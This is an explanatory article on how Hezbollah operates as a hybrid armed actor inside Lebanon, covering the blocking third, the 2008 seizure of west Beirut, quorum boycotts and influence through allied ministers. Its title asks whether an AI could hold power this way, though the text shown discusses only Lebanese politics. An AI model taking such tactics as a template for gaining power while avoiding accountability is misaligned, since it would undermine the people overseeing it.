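# Armed movements inside recognized states, and whether an AI could hold power the same way

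## What is a hybrid actor?

A hybrid actor is an armed movement that works through, with and against the state it operates in, while keeping its own chain of command. The standard example is Hezbollah, a Shia Muslim party and militia that emerged in Lebanon in 1982, after Israel invaded the country. Hezbollah has members of parliament, ministers, a welfare network and an army that takes no orders from the Lebanese government. On 1 December 2026, the cabinet discussed a truckload of explosives that the police had seized and Hezbollah had acknowledged as its own. Hezbollah's two ministers, including the health minister, Rakan Nassereddine, explained the party's position and walked out, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026), and the cabinet sent the case to the court for national security crimes.

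A movement's host state is the internationally recognized state it operates inside. A patron is a foreign state that funds, arms or protects the movement without necessarily controlling it. Hezbollah's host state is Lebanon, and its patron is Iran.

### The monopoly of force

The usual definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a body that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" on its own territory. He allowed that people other than soldiers and police may use force lawfully, but only as far as the state permits. A bank guard with a licensed pistol doesn't break the monopoly, because the state issued the licence and can take it back.

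Hezbollah is an awkward case for this test because for years it had a kind of licence. A new Lebanese cabinet presents parliament with a policy programme, the ministerial statement, when it asks for a vote of confidence. Lina Khatib (2021) notes in *How Hezbollah holds sway over the Lebanese state* that from 2008 onwards several of these statements recognized Hezbollah's right to bear arms in the country's defence. But the first of them came after Hezbollah had taken over part of Beirut by force, and Khatib describes the state as having adopted the wording under coercion. When the government declared the movement's military activities illegal in March 2026, Hezbollah went on moving explosives. A state has no monopoly in Weber's sense if an armed group can force it to grant a licence and then ignore the licence's withdrawal.

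Much of law and diplomacy depends on whether an armed group is part of the state. The international lawyer Erica Gaston (2021), in *Practical Challenges and Hybrid Hypocrisy*, describes hybrid groups as keeping one foot inside the state and one outside. They hold titles and offices but keep some of their fighters and income outside state control. Governments have few tools for dealing with such groups. Some kinds of funding can go only to state bodies, and some sanctions apply only to non-state groups, even when state bodies have done the same thing. A Western government that lists Hezbollah as a terrorist organization but wants to pay for Lebanese hospitals has to deal with a ministry headed by a Hezbollah minister.

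Gaston doubts that naming the middle category changes much, since the laws stay the same. She also thinks ties to Iran explain more of Western policy than hybrid status does. The Iraqi parliament had legalized the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF), an umbrella group of mostly Iran-friendly paramilitaries, but the United States called PMF leaders "militias" and "terrorists" while backing Sunni tribal forces with weaker legal standing. Others object that the concept misreads the state itself, at least in Iraq, where such groups are hard to tell apart from the government.

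### Two scales

Cambanis, Esfandiary and colleagues developed the concept in *Hybrid Actors*, a 2019 study of seven armed groups in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq for the Century Foundation, an American think tank. They define a hybrid actor as an armed group that sometimes works alongside the state and sometimes competes with it. Such a group wants some of the state's authority but not all of it. If it lasts, it tends to carve out official fiefdoms within the state, and it builds a constituency, people who support and depend on it, by providing security, services and ideological guidance. Three of the researchers, writing for the political science site Good Authority, added that hybrid actors raise their own revenue and have their own military forces.

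A hybrid actor differs from a proxy, which is an armed group that a foreign government controls and uses for its own ends, though it may look independent. Nearly all hybrid actors also have a foreign patron, but they have room to make their own policy and need to keep the support of people at home.

Cambanis and colleagues measure armed groups on two scales. "Stateness" is how far a group tries to take on the functions of a state, and autonomy is how far it can act independently of its patron. The study's labels for particular groups suggest roughly where each one falls on both scales.

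Hezbollah, the study's model hybrid actor, ranks high on stateness because it fights wars, conducts diplomacy and provides services, though it leaves much of ordinary government to the state. It relies on Iran but has far more autonomy than a proxy. Kata'eb Hezbollah, a separate Iraqi militia, is the study's example of a classic proxy and so ranks near the bottom for autonomy. The Islamic State, the jihadist movement that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, belongs at the top of both scales because it set out to perform every function of a state and had no patron state to obey.

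The Islamic State outscores Hezbollah on stateness and autonomy, yet the researchers found very few hybrid qualities in it. The scales alone cannot explain this result, which comes from how each group treats its host state. The Islamic State wanted to destroy the existing states and build a new one, while Hezbollah needs Lebanon to keep its ministries, budget and borders. A hybrid actor can badly weaken its host state, but it has reasons to preserve it.

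Groups can also change from one type to another. The Badr Brigade was an Iranian proxy during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s and later became one of the hybrid groups in the PMF. Cambanis and colleagues link lasting success to a loyal constituency, durable relations with states (including the patron) and a coherent ideology. They also note that many of these groups grew because a state had failed to provide security or services, and that once established, they become a main obstacle to the state's recovery.

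Amal, Lebanon's other large Shia movement, shows that a militia can stop being a hybrid actor. It began decades ago as an armed group in circumstances much like Hezbollah's, and the Century Foundation now classes it as a traditional political actor. Its leader, Nabih Berri, is the speaker of parliament and exerts influence the way politicians do. When the explosives case first came before the cabinet in October 2026, local media reported that Berri had advised the president and the prime minister against sending it to the security court, to avoid a confrontation with Hezbollah. Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026) records that Berri publicly backed the national army, saying "The army is a red line". Even an ordinary party in Lebanon can be involved in violence, however. The US Department of State's *2021 Report on International Religious Freedom* lists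 Amal members alongside Hezbollah's in clashes in October 2021 with supporters of the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party.

### Power without responsibility

Khatib, who directed the Middle East programme at the London institute Chatham House, focuses on accountability. She calls Hezbollah hybrid because people regard it as a non-state actor and it takes no orders from the state, yet the state grants it legitimacy for helping to defend the country against external threats. She describes the result as "power without responsibility". The researchers writing for Good Authority noticed the same thing in Iraq during the 2019 protests, when militias declared their support for gradual reform. That position let them take credit for any progress and avoid blame for continuing failures.

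Khatib argues that Hezbollah influences and controls the Lebanese state itself, from within its institutions as well as from outside. Khatib therefore sets aside the more familiar description of Hezbollah as "a state within a state", which suggests that the group governs its own areas and the Lebanese government governs the rest. That description fits Hezbollah's presence in the southern suburbs of Beirut but misses its presence in the civil service. It was still in use in the US Department of State's religious freedom report for 2023, which cited analysts on the group's "state-within-a-state privileges". Khatib grants that Lebanon's other parties also treat ministries as a source of money and jobs. They lack Hezbollah's security apparatus, and none of them has a militia that could rival the group.

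Khatib argues that Hezbollah does not use its force to take over Lebanon because it would lose by doing so. Lebanon's other communities would probably look abroad for weapons and money, and the country would slide back into civil war. Western governments that class Hezbollah as a terrorist organization would cut off the aid that Lebanon's economy depends on. Hezbollah would also have to answer alone for public services in a nearly bankrupt state, whereas with only a couple of ministers it can blame the other parties in government. The argument is persuasive for 2021, when Khatib made it and when no domestic rival could challenge Hezbollah. But Hezbollah's calculation could change if the state stopped tolerating the arrangement.

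Hezbollah has been without the government's approval for its weapons since March 2026. Such approval is one element of Khatib's definition of a hybrid actor. Hezbollah still fits the Century Foundation's definition, which requires only that a group sometimes work with the state and sometimes against it.

### What a hybrid actor is not

A hybrid actor wants a share of the government in the capital, unlike a breakaway territory, which runs its own government and wants to leave the state or has already left. It holds only some of the offices of state and makes many of its own decisions, whereas a puppet government fills those offices on behalf of a foreign power. It has a programme for the country, which a criminal gang lacks; a gang may keep gunmen and buy officials, but it does so for profit. It also has a separate army, which an ordinary party with a militant past has given up.

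Real groups do not always fit these categories. Khatib reports that Hezbollah is involved in drug trafficking and money laundering, so its purposes distinguish it from a gang more than its conduct does. Researchers also use the term "hybrid actor" differently. Jokinen, Normark and Fredholm's *Hybrid threats from non-state actors* lists armed groups separately from "de facto regimes" that control territory and population. Gaston's examples of hybrid actors, by contrast, include Yemen's Houthis and the Kurdish-led forces of north-eastern Syria, which in 2021 governed large areas with little reference to the official government. The Century Foundation's narrower sense is more useful for studying how a movement gains power through a state's own institutions, because a group that has built a separate administration needs them less.

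### How Lebanon divides its offices

Hezbollah entered government under an unusual constitution. Lebanon recognizes 18 religious communities: 12 Christian, five Muslim and one Jewish, though some legal sources count 19. None is close to a majority. The last census was in 1932, but the polling firm Statistics Lebanon, whose figures the US Department of State uses, estimates that about 32 percent of citizens are Shia Muslim, 31 percent Sunni Muslim and just over 30 percent Christian across all churches. Most of the rest are Druze, whom the system counts among the Muslim communities.

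The power-sharing system divides public office among these communities. The president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Similar customs govern senior posts in the civil service, the courts and the security forces. The army commander, for example, is a Maronite. Under Lebanese political norms, a cabinet is legitimate only if it includes all the major communities.

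Many accounts trace the division of the top three offices to the National Pact of 1943, an unwritten agreement between the Maronite president and the Sunni prime minister of the day. But Issam Saliba argues in the Law Library of Congress' *Lebanon* (2010) that the two leaders agreed on independence from France and on Lebanon's Arab identity, and that the allocation of the offices developed later by custom. Parliament elected an Orthodox Christian as speaker in 1946, which would be hard to explain if the pact had reserved the post for a Shia. Custom carries so much weight in Lebanon that parties able to change what everyone accepts as normal can change how the country is governed without amending its constitution.

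Civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975, and the surviving members of the last elected parliament negotiated its end in the Saudi city of Taif in 1989. The Taif Agreement still divided power among religious communities but changed their shares. Christians and Muslims would hold equal numbers of seats in parliament, replacing a ratio of six Christians to five Muslims. Executive power passed from the president to the cabinet as a whole. Under the text in UN Peacemaker's *Taif Accords* (2024), major decisions, among them war and peace, the budget and senior appointments, need the approval of two thirds of the ministers, and the cabinet falls if it loses more than a third of its members. A bloc of more than a third of the ministers can therefore stop major decisions or bring down the cabinet by resigning. Lebanese politicians call such a bloc the blocking third.

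The agreement's terms on force followed Weber almost exactly. The cabinet would control the armed forces, and the state would use its own troops to extend its authority over the whole country. All militias, Lebanese and foreign, would disband and hand over their weapons within six months. The Christian and Druze militias did disband, according to *Paramilitary Groups*, the Peace Accords Matrix's record of how this part of the agreement was carried out. Hezbollah kept its weapons, with Iran's backing. In Annahar's *Lebanon's unfinished peace*, the constitutional expert Said Malek says arms outside the state's authority are the main reason Lebanon has still not fully carried out the agreement.

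## How did Hezbollah come to be inside the Lebanese state?

Several of Hezbollah's founders, including Hassan Nasrallah, who later led it, had left Amal, the older Shia movement, because Amal's leaders decided to join the Lebanese cabinet. They combined with smaller Islamist groups to fight the Israeli army that had invaded in 1982. Iran supplied them and Syria backed them. *Hizbullah's Identity Construction* (Alagha, 2011) traces how the movement they built came to demand more than a third of the cabinet's seats.

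### The 1985 manifesto

Hezbollah set out its programme in an Open Letter on 16 February 1985 (translated in full in Avon and Khatchadourian 2012, *Hezbollah*). The movement called Lebanon's political order "fundamentally unjust, neither reformable nor modifiable". It considered taking part in any ministry of such a state "mad", and it dismissed opposition parties that accepted the constitution as servants of the regime. Hezbollah placed itself under Iran's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, and followed his doctrine that an Islamic jurist should rule.

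The letter's writers wanted an Islamic state in Lebanon but promised not to impose one by force. They were sure that the Lebanese would choose Islam if free to choose. Alagha argues that talk of an Islamic state alienated other communities and kept Hezbollah from any effective role in politics. Hezbollah officials later conceded that Lebanon's many sects made such a state impossible in practice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What does Hezbollah want*.

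### Keeping the arms, entering parliament

According to Khatib, Hezbollah avoided the Taif Agreement's ban on militias because of another clause, which committed Lebanon to taking "all the steps necessary" to free its territory from Israeli occupation. At the time, Israel held a strip of about 850 square kilometres along the southern border. The negotiators had not mentioned Hezbollah or a "resistance", but the government relied on this clause to treat Hezbollah as a resistance movement rather than a militia.

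Syria could enforce that reading because its army controlled Lebanon after the civil war. Meier (2018), in *Hizbullah's Shaping Lebanon Statehood*, traces Hezbollah's role in the south to an agreement between Syria and Iran at the end of 1990. In 1993 the Lebanese cabinet wanted to send the army south to stop Hezbollah's operations, but the army commander, Emile Lahoud, refused. He became president in 1998. The exemption had a basis in the text of Taif, but it survived because the people who might have challenged it could not make the army obey.

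In 1992 Lebanon held its first parliamentary election in twenty years. After a heated internal debate, Hezbollah's leaders concluded that the benefits of running outweighed the harm. They asked Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, for a religious ruling, and he approved. Hezbollah's list won 12 of the 128 seats, including four for Sunni and Christian sympathizers. Serving in parliament gave the movement legitimacy and a wider following, and it had few drawbacks because a small opposition bloc did not have to answer for what the government did. Hezbollah's members voted against new cabinets until 1996 and abstained on them from 1998 to 2004.

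Hezbollah stayed out of the cabinet throughout these years because its leaders did not want to share responsibility for decisions that other ministers could pass over their objections. They also did not need ministers of their own while Syria had troops in the country and protected them.

### The Israeli withdrawal and the Shebaa Farms

Israel pulled out of southern Lebanon in May 2000. This was Hezbollah's greatest military success, and it removed the reason the state had given for letting the movement keep its weapons. Khatib says Hezbollah's power before 2000 therefore had an "expiry date", and argues that its leaders had to plan for what would follow an Israeli withdrawal.

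The Shebaa Farms gave Hezbollah a new reason to keep its weapons. Israel still held this small area on the border. Some residents say the land is Syrian, but the Lebanese government and Hezbollah maintain that it is Lebanese. If they are right, the occupation had not ended, and there was still a case for armed resistance. Meier reports that this argument persuaded many Lebanese, while some Christian groups held that Hezbollah's right to bear arms had ended with the Israeli withdrawal. In March 2006 the country's fourteen leading politicians, including Hezbollah's opponents, agreed that the farms were Lebanese. Hezbollah needed more than that, because the agreement did not settle whether Hezbollah or the army should recover the land.

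Syria, Hezbollah's protector, left Lebanon soon afterwards. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1559, which called for Lebanon's remaining militias to disband. In February 2005 assassins killed Rafic Hariri, a former prime minister, and many Lebanese blamed Syria. Two rival coalitions took their names from the dates of huge demonstrations the next month. Hezbollah led the March 8 coalition, which thanked Syria, while the March 14 coalition demanded that Syria leave. The last Syrian troops left in April, after 29 years.

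Hezbollah joined the cabinet in 2005 with two ministers because its leaders expected the new government to make decisions with grave consequences and wanted to influence its programme. According to Alagha, the two ministers helped to draft the part of the ministerial statement that recognized Hezbollah's right to continue its resistance in the Shebaa Farms. The state had therefore endorsed the principle of resistance through ordinary bargaining three years before the armed takeover of 2008. Khatib's description of the state as acting under coercion fits the broader wording of 2008 better than the principle itself.

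Two ministers could help write a programme but could not block a decision. In December 2005 the cabinet voted to ask for an international tribunal to try Hariri's killers. All five Shia ministers boycotted the cabinet for seven weeks in protest, and returned once the prime minister, Fouad Siniora, reaffirmed the right to resist. After the 2006 war with Israel, Hezbollah demanded a blocking third of cabinet seats for itself and its allies, who now included the Free Patriotic Movement, a large Christian party. Siniora refused, and six ministers resigned, too few to bring down the government. On 1 December 2006 Hezbollah and its allies began a sit-in in central Beirut that lasted almost eighteen months.

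### May 2008

Until then, Nasrallah had ruled out using Hezbollah's weapons against other Lebanese. After deadly street fighting in January 2007, he called any use of arms, by any party, treason. The government tested his position in May 2008.

At a meeting on 6 May 2008, the Lebanese cabinet declared Hezbollah's telephone network illegal. Hezbollah ran the network without any state oversight, and the ministers called it an attack on the state's sovereignty and finances. They promised to prosecute everyone involved. They also dismissed General Wafiq Shuqayr, the head of security at Beirut airport and an officer close to Hezbollah, saying he had used cameras there to monitor travellers.

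Labour unions had called a general strike for 7 May, and Hezbollah and its allies used it to block main roads, including routes to the airport and the port. On the night of 8 May, Hezbollah's fighters stormed west Beirut, where most of the ministries are, and forced the television channel, radio station and newspapers that supported the government to close. By 12 May the fighting had spread to the Shuf, the mountainous Druze heartland. The army stood aside because its soldiers came from every community and it might have split, as it had in the civil war. At least 67 people died. Democracy Now!'s *Lebanese Cabinet, Hezbollah Reach Unity Deal* (2008) described the fighting as the worst internal violence since the civil war.

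On 14 May a delegation from the Arab League arrived and the cabinet cancelled both decisions. The rival leaders then flew to Qatar, and after five days of talks they signed the Doha Agreement on 21 May. March 14 would have 16 of the 30 cabinet seats, the president three, and Hezbollah and its allies 11, just enough for a blocking third. The parties promised not to use weapons in domestic disputes, and parliament elected the army commander, Michel Suleiman, as president, filling a post that had been empty for six months.

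The Washington Institute judged at the time that Hezbollah had gained its top priority without any real concession on its arms. Qatar and Hezbollah had prevented serious discussion of the weapons, and the parties left the subject to a later national dialogue under the new president. Hezbollah got the veto within two weeks of using force, after eighteen months of protest had failed to win it.

### The "army, people, resistance" formula

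The unity government took office in July and in August presented its ministerial statement, which Foreign Policy Blogs (2008) published in translation. The government affirmed "the right of the Lebanese people, army and resistance" to liberate the Shebaa Farms and two neighbouring areas, and to defend the country "using all legal and possible means". Politicians shortened the wording to "the army, the people and the resistance", and later governments repeated versions of it until a new cabinet dropped it in 2025.

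The formula gave Hezbollah a permanent task, defending the country, whereas the old argument from occupation would no longer apply once the Shebaa Farms were liberated. It also listed the resistance separately from the army. Khatib points out that this put Hezbollah beyond the reach of the usual programmes for disarming fighters and absorbing them into state forces. In her view, the statement amounted to changing the constitution without amending it.

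Khatib mainly objects that the state granted a right without attaching any duties. The government did not say who commanded the resistance or who decided when it should fight. It did not require Hezbollah to inform the cabinet or the army of its plans, and it set no penalty for turning its weapons on Lebanese citizens, although Hezbollah had done so three months earlier. The formula included "the people" but gave them no say in how anyone used it. Hezbollah could now argue that the state had authorized it to fight without the two-thirds cabinet vote that Taif requires for war.

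In the rest of the statement, however, the ministers recalled that at Doha they had agreed to "restrict military and security power to the state only". Directly after the passage on the resistance, they committed themselves to every clause of Security Council Resolution 1701, which had ended the 2006 war and called for Hezbollah to disarm. They also promised to work towards a national defence strategy. A court could have read the formula narrowly in light of these commitments. In practice, each side quoted the sentences it liked, and only Hezbollah had the means to act on its reading.

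### The dispute over the weapons

Hezbollah's case for its arms changed as its position improved. In September 2006 Nasrallah said that before Hezbollah gave them up, Israel would have to leave the Shebaa Farms, release its Lebanese prisoners and hand over maps of its minefields. "We will not keep our weapons forever," he said. By November 2009, when he presented a new manifesto to update the Open Letter, the movement had moved towards a permanent role. It argued that it should keep arming itself to defend Lebanon and that the state should make this part of its own strategy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Hezbollah Manifesto Emphasizes Political Role in a United Lebanon*. The Lebanese historian Traboulsi, in *Hezbollah's New Political Platform*, noted that Hezbollah increasingly presented itself as a "force of national defense".

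In the manifesto, Hezbollah also completed its turn towards the system it had once called beyond reform. Avon and Khatchadourian observe that Islamic government had moved into the background and that Hezbollah mentioned the authority of the Iranian jurist only once. Hezbollah still wanted to abolish the division of offices by religion, but held that until then Lebanon should be governed by agreement among the parties as well as by election results. This principle suited Hezbollah, whose coalition had lost that June's election by 57 seats to 71 and still expected a share of power. The Belfer Center (2026) describes the document as an attempt to manage two identities that often conflict, one Iranian and religious, the other Lebanese and national.

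The manifesto rested on a practical argument about deterrence. Israel had invaded Lebanon more than once, and the Lebanese army was too weak to stop it. In 2009 Nasrallah threatened to strike Tel Aviv if Israel bombed Beirut. *Hezbollah's Military Role and the Dilemma of Sovereignty and Deterrence in Lebanon*, a project at the American University of Beirut, supports part of this argument, criticizing disarmament plans that ignore the state's limited military capacity and the threats from outside.

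Hezbollah's opponents answered that Taif and Resolutions 1559 and 1701 plainly ruled the weapons out. They could also point out that in August 2006 Hezbollah's own ministers had approved Resolution 1701 and Siniora's seven-point plan, which reserved the use of force to the state. Hezbollah renounced the plan nine months later. After the 2009 manifesto appeared, the incoming labour minister, Boutros Harb, complained to American diplomats that Nasrallah had undermined the national dialogue by deciding in advance that the resistance would have a place in the defence strategy (embassy cable released by WikiLeaks, 2009).

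The opponents have the better legal argument. The exemption rested on a contested reading of one clause in Taif, and no ministerial statement could cancel a Security Council resolution. The deterrence argument is harder to dismiss, since disarming Hezbollah would not by itself have given Lebanon an army able to defend it. Hezbollah cited the army's weakness as its justification, but Khatib notes that its special status depended on the army staying weak, and that Syria had helped to keep it so. Hezbollah's rockets had also failed to deter Israel in 2006, when a Hezbollah raid across the border set off the war.

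### Why not take the whole state?

In May 2008 Hezbollah held half the capital, and no Lebanese force was willing to fight it for long. Hezbollah then handed its positions to the army and settled for 11 cabinet seats. Khatib attributes such restraint to a desire to avoid civil war, accountability, sanctions on the whole country and the loss of foreign aid, though some of these reasons are more convincing than others.

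The events of that month give some support to the fear of civil war. A limited operation of about a week killed dozens of people and spread to Druze areas outside Beirut. The army stayed out because it might have split, which would have given Hezbollah's rivals trained men and weapons. But those rivals gave way within days, and Khatib's prediction concerns a longer conflict, which Hezbollah never risked.

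The events of 2020 came closest to testing whether Hezbollah could be held accountable. Its opponents refused to join the cabinet formed that January, and Khatib considers that Hezbollah controlled it entirely. The cabinet resigned after the explosion at Beirut's port in August. In talks on the next government, Hezbollah then asked for both the health and the finance ministries. The cabinet had taken the blame while Hezbollah kept its bargaining power, much as Khatib's argument would predict. Hezbollah did not escape blame entirely, however, because the protesters who filled the streets from October 2019 already counted it among the parties that had ruined the country.

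The record on sanctions also supports her argument. The United States has listed Hezbollah as a terrorist organization since 1997 and has penalized its officials and businesses, but it did not treat Lebanon as a whole the same way. That protection lasts only as long as foreign governments choose to distinguish the movement from the state.

Aid explains Hezbollah's restraint better in 2021, when Khatib was writing, than in 2008. By 2021 Lebanon was close to bankruptcy and sanctions had reduced what Iran could give. Iranian money was plentiful after the 2006 war, but even then it would not have supported a country. Alagha puts Hezbollah's budget for reconstruction and land purchases at about $4 billion, while the UN estimated war damage and lost revenue at $15 billion. Sharing power kept other money coming. From late 2009 a senior Hezbollah official ran the government office that awarded contracts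 for EU-funded waste plants.

Alagha is less inclined than Khatib to see Hezbollah as content with partial power. He describes it as gradually trying to dominate the political system through alliances, with the veto as one step. Hezbollah's conduct before the 2009 election is hard to reconcile with that account. Nasrallah promised that if his coalition won a majority, it would give the losing side a blocking third. March 14 rejected the offer and won the election. According to Khatib, Hezbollah's side kept its veto in the next cabinet anyway.

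## How did Hezbollah steer the state from within?

Hezbollah held only one or two seats in each of the six cabinets formed between July 2005 and May 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lebanon's 2018 Elections* (2018), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Most of its influence came through other parties' ministers and officials well below cabinet rank. It also relied heavily on rules that let a minority block state action.

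### The veto in the cabinet

The blocking third, a bloc of more than a third of the ministers, gets its power from Articles 65 and 69 of the constitution. Article 65 also requires two thirds of ministers to attend for the cabinet to meet, so the bloc can prevent meetings by staying away.

In a cabinet of 30, a major decision needs 20 votes, so 11 ministers can block it but ten cannot. The same 11 can also bring down the cabinet by resigning, because under Article 69 it falls when it loses more than a third of its members. The table gives the numbers for bodies of other sizes, including parliament.

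| Body and purpose | Number needed | Number who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet of 30, major decision | 20 | 11 |
| Cabinet of 24, major decision | 16 | 9 |
| Cabinet of 20, major decision | 14 | 7 |
| Parliament of 128, quorum to elect a president | 86 | 43 |
| Parliament of 128, quorum for ordinary business | 65 | 64 |

The six ministers who resigned in 2006 were three short of the number needed to bring down the cabinet of 24. At Doha in 2008, Hezbollah's side won 11 seats in a cabinet of 30, exactly the number needed to bring it down.

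Hezbollah and its allies brought down Lebanon's government on 12 January 2011 by resigning from the cabinet. An international tribunal was about to issue its first indictments for the murder of Rafic Hariri, and the press expected them to name members of Hezbollah. The opposition ministers demanded an immediate cabinet meeting about the tribunal, but the prime minister, Hariri's son Saad, refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hezbollah-led pullout brings down Lebanon's government* reports that the opposition had only ten ministers. Adnan as-Sayyed, a minister of state who represented President Suleiman, was the eleventh to resign. Saad Hariri was at the White House with Barack Obama when the ministers announced their resignations.

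By Khatib's count, Hezbollah and its allies held a third of the cabinet plus one seat, enough for a veto, from 2008 to 2019. In the cabinet that fell in 2011, the extra seat formally belonged to the president, so the veto worked only because his minister cooperated. Toppling the government did not stop the tribunal, which convicted a Hezbollah member in his absence in 2020.

Ministers can sometimes paralyse the cabinet with fewer than a third of the seats. The preamble to the constitution denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the "pact of co-existence". The Law Library of Congress notes that the drafters did not explain which pact they meant or what should happen to an authority that broke it. The Library reads the Doha Agreement as acknowledging that the government, however large its majority, needs the consent of every major religious community for any major decision. Hezbollah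 and Amal could give or withhold that consent for the Shia. They won all 27 seats reserved for Shia deputies in the 2018 election, according to *Calling into Question Hezbollah's Electoral "Takeover"* (Atallah, 2018), an analysis by the director of a Beirut research centre. If their ministers walked out, nobody else could easily claim to represent the community.

Hezbollah and Amal boycotted the cabinet from 12 October 2021 because they wanted it to remove Tarek Bitar, the judge investigating the explosion at Beirut's port. In December, The National's *Hezbollah's inability to remove a judge has Lebanon in a standstill* (2021) reported that the cabinet had not met for weeks, in the middle of an economic collapse. The International Crisis Group (2022) noted that the parties returned in January, saying that Lebanon had to pass a budget and advance its talks with the International Monetary Fund.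 The boycott had stopped the government from working, but it had not forced Bitar's removal.

### The presidential vacancy of 2014 to 2016

Hezbollah had more success with the presidency. Parliament elects the president, and under Article 49 a candidate needs two thirds of the votes in the first ballot and a simple majority in later ones. The constitution is unclear about how many deputies must attend. In 2008 politicians disagreed over whether a simple majority was enough or two thirds were needed, and the Doha Agreement ended the presidential vacancy without settling the question. In practice, parliament has required two thirds, or 86 of its 128 deputies, so 43 absentees can prevent an election.

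Michel Suleiman's term ended in May 2014. Deputies had completed one ballot that year. Samir Geagea, the Lebanese Forces leader and a strong opponent of Hezbollah, received 48 votes, Henri Helou 16 and a third candidate one, while 52 deputies from the March 8 coalition cast blank ballots, according to Al Bawaba's *Lebanon fails to elect president for 35th consecutive session*. No candidate came near the two thirds needed in the first ballot, but the three candidates' votes add up to 65, exactly the simple majority needed in a second. If March 8 had kept attending, the other deputies could in principle have agreed on one candidate and won.

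Hezbollah wanted Michel Aoun, the leader of the Free Patriotic Movement, as president, and both parties' deputies stayed away from the sessions that followed. Amal sent its deputies, and Naharnet's *Parliament Fails to Elect President for 15th Time* lists its bloc among the 54 deputies who attended one session in late 2014. The Congressional Research Service gives the March 8 coalition 57 seats in that parliament. Without Amal's 13, the coalition could keep 44 deputies away, one more than it needed. Hezbollah had 13 of those deputies and Aoun's party had 19, so the blockade also depended on 12 deputies from six smaller parties.

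The boycott does not explain all the empty seats. *Presidential election session's quorum not met* (Andraos Aziz, 2016) reports that 58 deputies attended on 8 February 2016, 13 of them from the March 8 alliance. At most 44 of the 70 absences could have been part of the boycott. Presumably many of the other deputies saw no point in attending a session that was bound to fail. *Lebanon fails for 36th time to elect a new president* (Al Bawaba, 2016) reports that attendance rose to 72 on 2 March, which was still 14 short of a quorum.

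By then the leading candidates were both allies of Hezbollah. Geagea had given up his own bid and endorsed Aoun, his longtime rival. Saad Hariri's bloc supported Sleiman Frangieh, the leader of Marada, a smaller Christian party in March 8. Hezbollah announced that its deputies would attend the electoral session only if the parties first agreed to elect Aoun, Naharnet reported. Berri suggested that the candidates go to parliament and let the one with the most votes win, but Hezbollah would not risk an open contest even between two allies. Nobody could make the deputies attend, though Fouad Siniora, the former prime minister, objected that the constitution obliges them to, as Naharnet's *Presidential Elections Postponed again, New Session Set for September* records.

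In October 2016 Hariri agreed to support Aoun for president in return for becoming prime minister. Parliament elected Aoun on 31 October with 83 votes in a later ballot, after he fell short of the 86 needed in the first. DW's *Lebanon's parliament elects president* (2016) reported 45 failed sessions over the previous 29 months. Hezbollah got the president it wanted but had to accept Hariri, a rival, back as prime minister.

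Hezbollah tried the same method in June 2023, during the next vacancy. In the first ballot, Jihad Azour, an International Monetary Fund official backed by the main Christian parties, won 59 votes to Frangieh's 51. Azour needed six more votes to win in a second ballot. DW's *Lebanon fails to elect president for 12th time* reports that Hezbollah's deputies and their allies then left the chamber, which broke the quorum. This stopped Azour, but they did not have enough votes to elect Frangieh.

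Blocking an ordinary law is harder. Khatib writes that even before 2018 Hezbollah could deny parliament a quorum by asking its allies to stay away. But ordinary business needs only 65 deputies, so 64 would have to be absent. March 8 had 57 and would have needed help from other parties. Committees were an easier route because Hezbollah and its allies sat on all of them and could postpone the review of a bill indefinitely. According to Khatib, Hezbollah used the committee on women and children to block a bill to raise the minimum age of marriage, which it saw as taking power from the religious courts.

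### Governing through allies

The alliance that made Aoun president began ten years earlier, when he and Nasrallah signed a memorandum of understanding in a Beirut church on 6 February 2006. In it, Hezbollah and the Free Patriotic Movement (2006) called "consensual democracy" the basis of government in Lebanon and treated the country as not yet ready for majority rule. This principle favours a minority veto, which Hezbollah demanded later that year. The parties also agreed that Hezbollah's weapons had a purpose as long as Israel occupied the Shebaa Farms, held Lebanese prisoners and threatened the country. They called for a national dialogue to work out a defence strategy and urged the government to free the security services from political patronage.

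Both parties gained from the agreement. Hezbollah got a large Christian partner at a time when many Lebanese blamed it and Syria for Hariri's murder. The Free Patriotic Movement went on to hold more ministries than any other Christian party.

The March 8 coalition, which included Hezbollah, won a majority of parliament's 128 seats in the 2018 election. Khatib counts 72 seats, 13 of them Hezbollah's, while the Congressional Research Service counts 68, up from 57. Khatib gives the earlier total as 44, which looks like the coalition's percentage share mistaken for a number of seats. Israel's education minister responded to the results by tweeting "Hezbollah = Lebanon".

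In *Lebanon ≠ Hezbollah*, Young (2018), a commentator at the Carnegie Middle East Center, considered that majority misleading because it included Aoun's party. As president, Aoun had begun to see himself as a guardian of the state and was working with Saad Hariri. According to Young, Hezbollah wanted enough deputies to block decisions even if Aoun deserted it, and the election gave it about a third of parliament. Counts differ on whether that was enough. The Congressional Research Service's table shows 46 seats without Aoun's party and its Christian allies, three more than the 43 needed to prevent a presidential election. *In Lebanon's Elections, More of the Same is Mostly Good News* gives Hezbollah and Amal 28 seats and about a dozen dependable allies, which would leave them slightly short.

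Khatib argues that Hezbollah had the upper hand over its allies and could set the coalition's direction, whereas Hariri's party could not do the same for March 14. Other evidence suggests a looser relationship. In December 2021, DW reported that Aoun had called for an end to the cabinet boycott over the port judge, in apparent criticism of Hezbollah. According to Naharnet, the Free Patriotic Movement's leadership had already concluded that the 2006 memorandum had protected Lebanon from civil strife but had failed to build the state and the rule of law. Robinson reported in *What Lebanon's Election Results Mean for Ending Its Crisis* that the coalition lost its majority in May 2022. Hezbollah could usually find enough allies to block a decision, but it could not count on them to do whatever it asked.

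Working through allies also spread the blame. When another party runs a ministry, that party's minister signs the contracts and answers for the results, even if Hezbollah partly benefits. Yusuf Finyanus of Marada was minister of transport and public works from 2016 to January 2020. In September 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned him, accusing him of steering contracts worth millions of dollars to companies that Hezbollah owned and moving ministry money to institutions linked to it. If the accusation is correct, Hezbollah was able to use a ministry that an ally ran, and Finyanus was sanctioned for it.

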